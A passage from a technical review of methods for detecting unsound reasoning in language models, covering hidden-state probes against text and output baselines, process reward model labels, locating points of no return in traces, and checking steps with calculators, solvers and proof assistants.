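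Length and format could reveal unsound arguments in this experiment because the models usually failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which anyone could see. A stronger model rarely makes such mistakes, so length and format wouldn't catch its unsound arguments. The result is a reason for caution about probes tested without a text baseline, because a probe in this experiment would have looked impressive without that comparison.

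Grading by shared keywords made the probe look even better, with an AUROC of 0.856, but the surface features reached 0.870. A keyword label partly measures the answer's wording, so anything that responds to wording, including a probe, will predict it. The effect persisted on new kinds of problem, although researchers often treat testing on them as a safeguard.

Yuan and colleagues did include a text baseline in their study of hidden error signals. They define the *concealment gap* as

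concealment gap = AUROC from hidden states − AUROC from text

and they measured it at the first step of a trace, where it was about 0.20. Their text classifier uses TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to those that appear in fewer documents. It ignores word order, so "10 + 7 = 17" and "17 + 7 = 10" look identical to it. It also saw only the first step, whereas the hidden state reflects the question too, and a human reader would have the question. With only 89 traces, the 95% interval for the hidden-state score alone is as wide as the gap itself. The 0.20 is good evidence that word counts are a poor way to find early errors. It says little about what a competent reader would miss.

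*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) compared a probe with a better reader and found no clear gap. The study used a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs each token through the same layers four times. The probe predicted whether the model's eventual answer would be correct from the first 48 tokens of reasoning on synthetic logic problems, in traces that hadn't yet stated an answer. Its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had written. That difference is larger than Yuan and colleagues' concealment gap, but a language model fine-tuned to predict correctness from the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe.

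Question difficulty also explained much of the result. On 1,164 further questions, token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did. But the probe detected more than difficulty. When Kirin compared a right and a wrong attempt at the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. The fine-tuned reader matched the probe on this comparison too. The early signs of failure were therefore real, but a reader trained to notice them could also find them in the text.

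### Giving the output probabilities a fair chance

Probes are trained on labelled examples, while the output probabilities they are compared with usually aren't. The threshold experiment shows how misleading this difference can be. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) gave both the same training on whether irrelevant details affect a model's confidence.

One of their problems gives an object's mass and speed, mentions the laboratory's floor area and asks for the kinetic energy. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 joules whether the floor area was 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres. But the probability it gave to that answer fell by a factor of about 2.8 between the first and last versions, a drop of 1.03 in the natural logarithm. The researchers used a computer algebra system to prove that the extra detail could not affect the answer. They called a problem sensitive if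 the logarithm fell by at least 0.5 between the first version and any other. Half of the 140 problems they labelled were sensitive for this model.

A probe on the hidden states just before the answer predicted which problems were sensitive with an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.651 for a word-count classifier on the question, 0.599 for a classifier on the model's written reasoning and 0.480 for another language model acting as judge. These results alone would have suggested that a large amount of information was hidden from the reader.

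The researchers then trained a classifier on the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. Its AUROC was 0.727. They compared it with the probe by scoring both on 10,000 random resamples of the problems. The probe's lead was 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so it's unclear whether the probe was better. The two may still differ, since 135 problems are too few to detect a difference of this size. The comparison also bears on unsound reasoning only indirectly, because the label is sensitivity to an irrelevant detail, and a problem could be sensitive even if the model answered all four versions correctly.

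A weak output baseline can make hidden states appear to contain much more information than the output. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took 50 multiple-choice questions, subtracted the average hidden state for the wrong options from the hidden state for the right option, and averaged the differences. They then picked the option that lay furthest along the resulting direction. On a set of science questions, this gave Gemma-2-2B an accuracy of 66.5%, compared with 44.4% for picking the option whose text had the highest probability under the model. They took this as a sign that the hidden states contain more information about correctness than the model uses in its output.

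The direction outperformed the probability of each option's text, but this doesn't show that the information was missing from the output. That probability is a weak baseline because it depends heavily on the option's wording. It also involved no training, while the direction came from 50 labelled questions. Labelling the options with letters and comparing the letters' probabilities would remove most of the effect of wording, and a classifier fitted to those probabilities would be an even fairer comparison.

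The direction's lead over output probabilities was largest on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions. The direction scored 72.1% to 81.2%, and output probabilities scored 28.7% to 39.5%. Output probabilities should do badly on such questions, because a popular misconception is very typical text. But the researchers fitted the direction on 50 examples from the same set, so it may partly reflect the wording of the true answers in that set.

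### Facts that a model recognizes but doesn't write

The best evidence for concealed information comes from factual recall. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe. The model has *hidden knowledge* if K is higher with the probe than with any score based on its outputs.

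One question in the study asks which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, and the right answer is Volvo Buses or Volvo, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Pairing each of the two correct candidate answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Ranking the answers by Gemma 2 9B's probability of writing them put the correct answer first in three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true and ranking by the probability of "True" put it first in five, and the probe put it first in all eight.

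Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. K was higher with the probe for every model and every type of question. The average gap was 40% in relative terms, so a K of 0.50 from the best output score would correspond to 0.70 from the probe. The gap was 14% for Llama-3-8B, 48% for Mistral-7B and 57% for Gemma. A smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B found a gap of 12.5%. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't written it once in 1,000 tries.

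This result is harder to explain away than most results about probes. K compares answers to the same question, so a probe gains nothing by recognizing hard questions. A badly placed threshold can't explain the gap either, because moving a threshold doesn't change a ranking. The comparison still favours the probe, because only the probe was trained and the researchers tested the output scores one at a time. A classifier trained to combine those scores might have closed some of the gap.

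Hidden states also add more information about correctness in some models than in others. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes with the strongest of four classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words, topic and expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B on Kazei's own question set, the probe's advantage in predicting correct answers was at most about 3 percentage points, which was within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, the advantage was 21 to 25 points on two sets of trivia questions. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers trained it to decline questions that it tended to get confidently wrong, and that the reports on the other models describe nothing similar. If that training caused the difference, developers may be able to create a strong internal signal. But the question-only classifiers didn't use output probabilities,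 so the result doesn't show that those probabilities lacked the information.

Some factual errors may leave no trace in a model's hidden states for a probe to detect. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, rather than whether its answer is true. When a false answer comes from something the model associates with the subject, the hidden states largely overlap with those for true answers, and standard detectors fail. False answers without such an association are much easier to detect. An unsound reasoning step that appears often in the training text might be hard to detect for the same reason, though the study didn't test reasoning.

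### Whether another model could tell

One test for privileged knowledge is to train a probe on one model's hidden states to predict whether a different model will answer correctly. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used this test with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, taking each model's hidden state at the last token of the question, before any answer. It compared a probe on the model's own hidden states with the best probe on another model's. The other models included one designed to represent the meaning of text.

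On the full question sets, access to a model's own hidden states gave no general advantage in predicting its success. For Qwen and Llama, the difference in AUROC on factual questions was between −0.012 and 0.002. Gemma's own probe led by about 0.02, but Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models' success, so they probably just represent questions better. No model had an advantage on mathematics.

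The researchers suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a real difference. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a signal that predicts Gemma's success usually predicts Qwen's too. The researchers therefore tested the same probes only on *disagreement subsets*, the questions that one model of a pair got right and the other got wrong.

On these subsets, a model's own hidden states had a statistically significant advantage for all three models on all three sets of factual questions. The paper summarizes it as about 5%, which is a share of the room for improvement:

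share = (own AUROC − best outside AUROC) ÷ (1 − best outside AUROC)

The leads themselves were only 0.015 to 0.034. For Gemma on one trivia set, the lead was 0.034 and the share 6.8%, which together imply an AUROC of about 0.50 for the best outside probe and 0.53 for Gemma's own. So a model's own hidden states did carry some privileged information, but on these questions even the better probe was close to guessing. (These scores average over layers. With the best layer, the lead was as large as 0.081.)

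The test also puts outside probes at a disadvantage. On questions where exactly one of the two models is right, any signal of Gemma's own success in its hidden states is misleading about the other model's success. The disagreement subsets are therefore good for showing that privileged information exists, but they are a poor measure of what a user would gain from it. The full question sets measure that better, and they usually showed no gain.

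The advantage on factual questions was absent in the early layers and grew through the later ones. Ashuach and colleagues think it reflects whether the model retrieves the particular fact from memory, which another model can't observe. But the probes also relied heavily on the question's topic, which any reader can see and which helps predict correctness because familiar topics are easier. When the researchers replaced each factual question with a list of its names and nouns, probes kept between 54% and 75% of their advantage over guessing.

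In mathematics, no model had a significant advantage even where the models disagreed (the difference ranged from −0.060 to 0.012). This suggests that any model of similar ability can detect how difficult a mathematics problem is. But the probes used only the question, so the result doesn't show whether a model's hidden states carry privileged information about a mistake it makes partway through a solution.

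### What a convincing demonstration would need

None of these experiments shows that hidden states contain information about unsound reasoning that a good reader of the trace would miss. Gekhman and colleagues' result is about facts rather than reasoning, and in the validity experiment the only text the reader saw was YES. A convincing test would use fluent traces whose individual steps have reliable labels, including traces that reach a correct answer through an invalid step. It would compare sound and unsound attempts at the same problem, so that the problem's difficulty couldn't reveal which attempts were unsound, and it would include invalid steps with plausible conclusions.

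The probe would then have to beat both a classifier fitted to the output probabilities and a strong language model, trained on the same labels, that reads the question and the trace. Scoring all the detectors on the same resamples, as Mishra and colleagues did, would show whether any lead is larger than chance would explain. Two detectors with the same AUROC may catch different errors, so measuring how much the probe adds to the other methods would also help, as Subhnil and colleagues did with a text baseline for their Qwen3 traces. To show that the information is also privileged, the probe would have to beat probes on the hidden states of other models that had read the same trace.

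It would also have to work on larger models. Most of the experiments above used models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest had 32 billion. In the validity experiment, the concealed part shrank from 0.076 to 0.008 as models grew. Factual recall shows no clear trend, since Qwen3-32B had nearly the same gap as a Llama model a quarter of its size. Ashuach and colleagues found a small advantage for Qwen3-32B's own hidden states on two of the three factual sets where models disagreed, and none in mathematics. Only a developer can run these tests on a leading closed model, because outsiders have no access to its hidden states.

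## Locating the step at which reasoning fails

A score for a whole trace can show that something is wrong, but not where. Locating the error requires defining the faulty step. Researchers define it either as the first step that is false or doesn't follow from what came before, or as the step after which the model no longer reaches the correct answer.

### Two meanings of "the faulty step"

A step is *locally valid* if it is right given the question and the earlier steps. A trace is *recoverable* at a given point if the model still has a reasonable chance of reaching the correct answer from there. To measure recoverability, researchers cut the trace at that point, have the model finish it several times and count the correct answers.

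Suppose a model must count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 2 or 3. The answer is 67 (50 + 33, minus the 16 multiples of 6 counted twice). The trace and counts below are invented.

| Step | What the model writes | Locally valid? | Correct answers in 8 continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (only the question) | | 7 |
| 1 | 50 of the numbers are divisible by 2. | Yes | 7 |
| 2 | 100 ÷ 3 is about 33.3, so 34 are divisible by 3. | No | 0 |
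| 3 | Check: the largest is 99 = 3 × 33, so there are 33, not 34. | Yes | 7 |
| 4 | So 50 + 33 = 83 are divisible by 2 or 3. | No | 0 |
| 5 | The answer is 83. | Only given step 4 | 0 |

The first invalid step is step 2, but the model corrects it immediately, so it doesn't affect the answer. The point of no return is step 4, which counts the multiples of 6 twice. A point of no return needn't contain an error, because a model can start a valid calculation that it can't finish. A model can also make an invalid step and still be able to reach the correct answer, as in attempt 3 at 51 ÷ 3.

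Some early instructions for human annotators combined the two meanings. *AutoPRM* (2024) uses a definition from Uesato and colleagues, in which a "significant error" is a step that is incorrect or that rules out a correct solution unless the model revises it. These two criteria can apply to different steps.

### What process reward models reward

Developers use the step scores from process reward models to train other models or to choose among solutions. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that researchers use the term both for models that judge whether a step is correct and for models that estimate the chance of eventual success. Which of the two a model learns depends on its training labels.

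Human labels mostly reward local validity. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people mark about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, with a positive label for a step that was correct and reasonable. Developers still train on this collection, called PRM800K, but many use cheaper labels from sampled continuations instead. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the two usual formulas:

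soft label = continuations that reach the correct answer ÷ all continuations

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches it, otherwise 0

These labels give a false step credit if the model can recover from it. If just one of the eight continuations from step 2 had corrected the error, the hard label would have marked that step as correct. *SCAN* (2025) makes the general point that a model trained on such labels learns how likely the model that wrote the continuations is to succeed, not whether the step is right. Correct steps can also be mislabeled, because the continuations can fail when the problem is hard, as *GenPRM* (2025) points out.

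Small samples make the labels noisy. If a continuation's true chance of success is 10%, there is a 43% chance that all eight fail, so the hard label is close to random. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore treats the label as a count, such as 0 out of 8, instead of an exact probability.

Some developers save computation by searching for the error instead of sampling from every step. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes the binary search in OmegaPRM, an earlier method. In the example, such a search might start at step 3 and, because the model still succeeds from there, move on to step 4. It would then label every step before step 4 as correct, including the false step 2. Another approach, which *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) attributes to Setlur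 and colleagues, adds a reward for steps that improve the chance of success, so the correction in step 3 would earn a large bonus.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares process reward models trained on different labels. It tests them on *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 3,400 mathematics solutions in which people marked the earliest error, if any. The F1 score on this benchmark is the harmonic mean of the percentage of flawed solutions in which a model finds the earliest error and the percentage of sound solutions it passes. A model that finds 4% of the errors and passes 95% of the sound solutions therefore scores about 8. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also had each model choose the best of eight solutions and measured how often the chosen answer was right.

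| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy when choosing from 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Another language model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Sampled continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |

Human labels gave by far the best results for finding errors, with the fewest examples. They had no such advantage for choosing answers. The differences there were small, and taking the most common answer scored 66.2%, higher than any of the models. A developer who tested only the choice of answers would have seen no reason to pay for human labels.

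The model trained on the larger set of sampled labels also rejected many sound solutions. On one group of olympiad problems, it passed only 41.3% of them, compared with 87.3% for the model trained on human labels. One would expect this if it had learned to estimate the chance of success, which is low early in a hard problem even when every step is valid. Part of its poor score therefore comes from learning to estimate something other than what ProcessBench measures.

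The researchers combined the two kinds of label by keeping only the examples where sampling and a language model agreed on the location of the error, about 40% of the total. A model trained on these examples found errors about as well as one trained on all the language model's labels.

A newer method gets its labels from Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated rules. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had a model write proofs in which each sentence came with a matching line of Lean code. The first line that Lean rejected marked the first faulty step, unless a second model judged that the error was only in the code. This produced 152,005 labelled steps in 10,634 proofs without human marking.

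They trained one 4-billion-parameter model on these labels and another on PRM800K. On 200 new proofs labelled the same way, the Lean-trained model labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of the proofs, against 60.3% for the PRM800K model. The PRM800K model scored higher on ProcessBench, with 83.0 against 74.9. One likely reason is that Lean rejects a true step that lacks enough justification, whereas ProcessBench counts missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity.

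The Lean labels are also inexact. Lean checks the code reliably, but its result applies to the sentence only if the code matches it. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 examine 99 of the proofs without seeing the labels. It found an error in one of the 52 labelled correct, but no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. After the researchers removed the kinds of failure that usually came from the code, Claude still judged 13 of every 30 flagged steps to be sound in the two largest remaining groups. Claude can also be wrong, but these figures suggest that many of the steps labelled faulty in the training data are sound.

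### Finding errors in open-ended proofs

When ProcessBench appeared, process reward models did badly on its harder problems, often worse than general language models prompted to critique the solution. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a survey, lists o1-mini as one of the strongest models tested. The benchmark no longer separates good checkers from very good ones. In tests by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol 79.8, while the small model trained on PRM800K scored 83.0. On PRMBench, where a language model inserted errors into correct solutions, four leading models and the small Lean-trained model all found the first error in 47% to 49% of cases. Disputable labels may partly explain why models of such different ability score so similarly.

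Most ProcessBench problems have a short final answer, which can help a checker. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent competition problems, 78.5% of them open-ended. Mathematically trained annotators spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. They marked a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake or used a result without proper support. Under these rules, 42% of the steps were wrong.

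Process reward models that did well on ProcessBench did badly here. For one 72-billion-parameter model, the F1 score for finding the first error fell from 78.3 to 37.3. GPT-5 scored 69.7 when asked for the first error directly, and 75.7 when it labelled every step and the researchers took the first one it rejected. The weakest checkers failed because they accepted nearly everything. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input, and an open 36-billion-parameter model accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

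Deciding whether a proof contains any error is easier than finding the error. In Pandit and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 decided whether proofs contained an error with a balanced accuracy of 89.7%. A year later, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured 86.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 85.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same proofs. The prompts differed, so the newer models may not be worse, but these results don't show the rapid improvement that models have made at solving problems.

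A checker sometimes also rejects a flawed proof without finding the actual flaw. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) scores models' judgements of advanced proofs first on the verdict alone, and then on whether the explanation and location of the error also agree with experts'. The stricter scoring lowered the models' F1 by 9.0 points on average, and the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 65.1.

### When a trace becomes unrecoverable

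Subhnil and colleagues used recoverability to define the kinds of failure in their Qwen3 traces, which came from models with 4 and 8 billion parameters (4B and 8B). Their definitions start from the *continuation value* V, the chance that a continuation from a given step reaches the correct answer. The *best reachable value* V* is the highest continuation value at that step or any later step in the same trace:

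V*ₜ = max(Vₜ, Vₜ₊₁, …, V_T)

The point of no return is the first step at which V* is 0.1 or less. In the example above, V* is 7/8 up to step 3 and 0 from step 4, so the point of no return is step 4. The estimated value is also 0 at step 2, but that step doesn't count because the trace recovers. A rule from earlier work, which chooses the first step with the lowest estimated value, would pick step 2. In the real traces, the two rules agreed on only 15% of the points of no return for the 4B model and 13% for the 8B model.

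These definitions divide incorrect traces into three types:

- A *capability gap* has a V* of 0.1 or less from the start, so the model had little chance on the problem.
- A *near miss* has a V* above 0.1 at every step, so another attempt from the end of the reasoning could still succeed.
- A *partway failure* (the paper's term is PIT) starts out recoverable and becomes unrecoverable at some later step.

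Of the 8B model's incorrect traces, about 53% were capability gaps, 38% were partway failures and 9% were near misses. More than half therefore had no point of no return in the reasoning, although they may have contained many invalid steps.

A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work and where the answer appeared, predicted whether answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The correctness probe scored 0.81, which was higher by less than the 0.05 margin the researchers had required in advance. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised the classifier's AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041.

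For the 8B model, the probe passed 81% of partway failures, 80% of capability gaps and 47% of near misses. Adjusting for the problem's difficulty, the trace's length, the position of the answer and the initial chance of success reduced the difference between partway failures and near misses to 12.5 percentage points. For the 4B model, the adjusted difference was only 3.7 points. A pass from this probe is therefore weak evidence that a trace didn't go wrong partway, but it is less certain how much the type of failure itself affects the pass rate.

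To find the point of no return, the researchers trained another probe that reads the whole trace and chooses a step. They compared it with a rule that uses only the number of steps, L:

predicted step = f × (L − 1), rounded to the nearest whole number

The fraction f comes from other traces. If f is 0.75 and a trace has 21 steps, the rule picks step 15. The rule works fairly well because points of no return tend to come late, with a median position 70% to 75% of the way through the trace.

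On 2,289 partway failures from the 4B model, the rule came within two steps of the right place 46.9% of the time. The probe averaged 46.3% in its better configuration and didn't beat the rule in any of ten training runs. The average difference could be due to chance (95% interval −2.6 to 1.4 points), so the result is stronger evidence that the probe doesn't improve on the rule than that it is worse. For the 8B model, the researchers tested only a probe that estimated continuation values, and it was clearly worse than the rule, at 42.9% against 50.3%.

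The hidden states may still contain some information about where the reasoning fails. On about a third of the traces, either the probe or the rule was right but not both, so the probe was not simply reproducing the rule's predictions. Averaging the predictions of five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points under one weighting of the training data, but did not clearly beat it under the other.

A search that used sampled continuations located 80.4% of the partway failures in a smaller collection to within two steps. It tested every second step until it had narrowed down the location, and tested an average of 6.6 positions per trace. Its score is much higher than the probe's, but the two aren't comparable, because the search used the same estimates that the researchers had used to define the correct locations. The 80.4% therefore measures how well a shortcut reproduces a full scan. The search also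 needs the problem's correct answer to mark each continuation, so it can help build training data but can't check a solution to an unsolved problem.

Noisy labels are probably the most serious limit on the negative result. The researchers estimated each value from only 4 to 16 continuations. When they relabelled 815 partway failures in the larger collection, 84 changed type. No probe could score perfectly against such labels, and the highest achievable score is unknown. A programming error also made the probes read some hidden states too early, and for about half the traces the reading for the final step came from an earlier step. The researchers did not repeat the tests with corrected positions. All the traces came from one model family working on hard mathematics.

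Any detector that runs while the model is writing has a further limitation, because V* depends on later steps in the trace. At step 2 of the example, nobody could be sure that the model would notice its slip at step 3. The researchers prove that a detector can't recover V* exactly when the text so far leaves it undetermined. They did not measure how often this happens, and this limitation doesn't explain why the probe that read completed traces failed.

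### Detecting local errors from the model's computation

Two other studies report success at finding local errors. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) examined how Llama 3.1 8B produced each step. They replaced some of the model's components with *transcoders*, which approximate the same calculations using a small number of active features that are easier to interpret. They then traced the output back to the features and input tokens that had influenced it. This produced an *attribution graph*, in which links show how the features and tokens influenced one another. A classifier used summary measurements of the graph, such as the number of active features and how densely they were linked, to predict whether the step was correct.

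| Task | Attribution graph, AUROC | Best other method, AUROC | Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.925 | 0.765 | 37% |
| True/false expressions | 0.759 | 0.588 | 79% |
| Grade-school word problems | 0.702 | 0.626 | 80% |

The arithmetic result is strong, but false alarms would make the method hard to use elsewhere. Only 0.2% of the steps in the true/false task were wrong. In 10,000 such steps, catching 19 of the 20 errors would mean flagging about 7,900 correct steps.

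The comparison methods were also weak. Ordinary probes had an AUROC of only 0.54 on arithmetic, much worse than Sun and colleagues' probes did on addition. The ordinary probes may have done worse because they averaged the hidden state over a whole step instead of reading it at the equals sign. The comparison did not include another language model reading the steps, and a calculator could have checked the arithmetic perfectly. Zhao and colleagues present the method as a way to study errors because it takes too much computation to be a practical checker.

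Classifiers trained on one task transferred poorly to others. A classifier trained on arithmetic had an AUROC of 0.570 on word problems, and one trained on word problems did slightly worse than guessing on true/false expressions. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the performance, so one classifier can learn several kinds of error if it is trained on examples of each.

In one case, the model was asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly found 5 + 9 = 14, then wrote 7 × 14 = 98 and finished with 105. The multiplication is correct, but the expression requires adding 7 to 14 first. The graph showed a highly active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero and had the model continue, it wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected a second error by strengthening a feature. These corrections are better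 evidence of a cause than a probe's accuracy alone, but two selected cases don't show how often such repairs work.

Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, treat the hidden states as a path, with one point for each step. Their idea is that valid steps move along the path in similar ways and the first error makes an unusual jump. They measure the jump by its *transport cost*, the average squared distance between a movement and the movements at correct steps. In a simplified form:

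cost = (distance from the average correct movement)² + spread of the correct movements

If the correct movements were 1, 2 and 3, a movement of 6 would score 16 (its squared distance from their average) plus 0.67 (their spread), or 16.67. The spread is the same for every step, so only the distance from the average affects the ranking.

Two detectors use this idea. The "teacher" uses the correct labels for the trace it is judging, so it can't be used on unlabeled traces. The "student" is trained to imitate the teacher using only the hidden states. On ProcessBench, the teacher had an AUROC of 0.910 for individual steps and found the exact first error in 68.7% of cases. The student had an AUROC of 0.750 and found the first error in 34.4% of cases, compared with 46.3% for a simple score based on the entropy of the token probabilities.

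The teacher's score is weak evidence that the hidden states contain a signal. The teacher measures each step's distance from the average of the trace's correct steps, and that average includes the correct steps being measured. Suppose a trace has three correct steps, and its wrong steps come from exactly the same distribution, so there is nothing to detect. The expected squared distance from the average will still be twice as large for the wrong steps as for the correct ones. Some of the teacher's success could therefore come from having the labels.

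The step-level AUROCs have another problem, because the researchers count every step after the first error as wrong. In a ten-step trace with its first error at step 6, a detector that scored each step only by its position would rank all the wrong steps above all the right ones. The first error comes at different steps in different traces, so this detector wouldn't be perfect overall, but it could still do well. The study has no position-only baseline, comparable to the length rule, to show how well.

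The student did much better on PRM800K, where it found 92.9% of first errors, but this fell to 9.7% when the researchers left PRM800K out of its training. Students trained on one model's hidden states and tested on another's had AUROCs between 0.334 and 0.585, compared with about 0.94 when tested on the same model. Alvarez and Baheri acknowledge that this is the main obstacle to using the method.

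### Different targets, and less to reconcile

Subhnil and colleagues correctly say that the other two studies measure local validity, which their own study does not target, so the findings do not directly contradict each other. An attribution graph that flagged the false claim at step 2 of the example would correctly identify an invalid step, but that step is not the point of no return.

Besides their targets, the two studies differ in their traces and labels. Zhao and colleagues used short traces without backtracking, often with one calculation per step and an exact label for it. Subhnil and colleagues used long traces divided into steps of at least 400 tokens, with labels from a few samples. A method could do better in the first setting simply because the task is easier and the labels are cleaner. With the teacher excluded, Alvarez and Baheri's results on ProcessBench resemble those of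 Subhnil and colleagues, in that the detector has some information about errors but locates them no better than a simple rule.

One result suggests that the choice of internal measurement matters. Subhnil and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish problems with capability gaps from those with partway failures. For the 8B model, the AUROC was 0.721 with transcoder features, 0.646 with hidden states, and 0.666 with the best method that used neither. Transcoders may make some information easier to extract, as they seemed to for Zhao and colleagues, but Subhnil and colleagues didn't test whether giving the classifier many more numbers of any kind would have helped as much.

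Testing whether local errors are easier to locate would require labelling the same traces for both local validity and recoverability, then comparing the same detectors against the length rule and a strong reader of the text. Recoverability is useful for deciding whether a model should continue or start again, but local validity is the target that matters for detecting unsound reasoning, because a trace that reaches the right answer through an invalid step has no point of no return.

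## External oracles: calculators, solvers and proof assistants

An *external oracle* is a checker outside the model, such as a calculator, whose verdict follows from fixed rules and doesn't depend on how persuasive the text is. A language model acting as a judge doesn't qualify, because its verdicts come from training and can change with the wording. Oracles are well suited to testing whether a step is locally valid, but they only accept input in a formal language. Most reasoning is in prose, so it has to be translated first, and translation is the weakest part of the process.

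### What each kind can check

A calculator or a short program can check a single computation. In the four attempts at 51 ÷ 3, it would reject the claim in attempts 2 and 4 that 30 + 24 is 51. A program can also test a general claim on many cases, but not on infinitely many. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but gives 41 × 41 at n = 40.

A *solver* searches for a situation that makes a set of statements all true. To test whether a conclusion follows from its premises, a user gives the solver the premises and the negation of the conclusion. If no situation makes them all true, the conclusion follows. Otherwise, the solver can return a counterexample. For "no dogs are cats; no canines are cats; so some dogs are canines", it could return a world with one dog, one canine that isn't a dog, and no cats. Solvers such as Z3 combine logic with arithmetic,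 but they may run out of time on hard problems.

A *proof assistant* such as Lean can handle the widest range of claims because a person or a model supplies the proof and the software only has to check it. This range includes claims about infinitely many cases, such as the formula n(n + 1)/2 for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), said in the talk *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* that Lean's main library, Mathlib, contained more than 270,000 theorems by May 2026.

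Even a perfect oracle can miss bad reasoning. Attempt 3 concluded that the answer is 17 because it ends in 7, but a calculator would find no errors in its arithmetic. A solver with built-in arithmetic would also accept "51 ÷ 3 = 17", because the equation is true regardless of the argument before it. To expose the gap, the translation has to represent the answer as a variable *q* and give the solver only what the argument has established, that *q* ends in 7. The solver can then return 7 as a counterexample to the claim that *q* is 17. An oracle therefore tests the reasoning, and not just the conclusion, only if the translation limits each step to what the argument has established.

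### Checking prose one step at a time

*Autoformalization* is machine translation of ordinary prose into a formal language. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, combined it with Z3 to check reasoning traces outside mathematics. For each step, their system does the following:

1. A language model translates the step into a logical formula. If it fails after several tries, the system marks the step *untranslatable*.
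2. Z3 checks whether the formula conflicts with the statements established so far. If it does, the step is a *contradiction*.
3. Z3 checks whether the formula follows from those statements. If it does, the step passes.
4. If the formula neither conflicts nor follows, a language model proposes unstated premises from the question, a source document or common sense. The step passes if it follows once the system adds them, and is *ungrounded* if it doesn't.

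In the paper's main example, the question is whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023. According to a document, a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with their parent. Here is the argument, shortened to three steps.

| Step | Formula | Premise the system adds |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | birth year = 2005, and lives with parent | The same statement, from the question |
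| So he is at most 18 in 2023. | age ≤ 18 | age ≤ current year − birth year, from common sense |
| So he qualifies. | qualifies | If age < 21 and lives with parent, then qualifies, from the document |

For the second step, Z3 searches for an age that is at most 2023 − 2005 but greater than 18. None exists, so the step follows. The third step follows because anyone who is at most 18 is under 21.

If the second step wrongly said "at most 15", Charlie would still qualify, so grading only the answer would miss the error. A solver would find the claim consistent with the premise in the table, which only sets an upper limit of 18, but not supported by it. The right label is therefore "ungrounded", although Feng and colleagues write that their system would report a contradiction. That would require another premise, that Charlie's age is at least the current year minus his birth year minus 1, or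 17. The step fails either way, but the explanation a user gets depends on which premises the language model supplied.

Without those added premises, the system passed only 0.6% to 3.3% of traces on the study's three question sets, because ordinary arguments leave so much unsaid. But a false premise such as "nobody born in 2005 is over 15 in 2023" would let the bad step through, since it doesn't conflict with anything already established. To catch such premises, the researchers added a language model as judge, so the final verdict no longer comes entirely from an oracle. The judge found 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable.

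The next table shows the full system's results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The last column is calculated from the paper's other figures.

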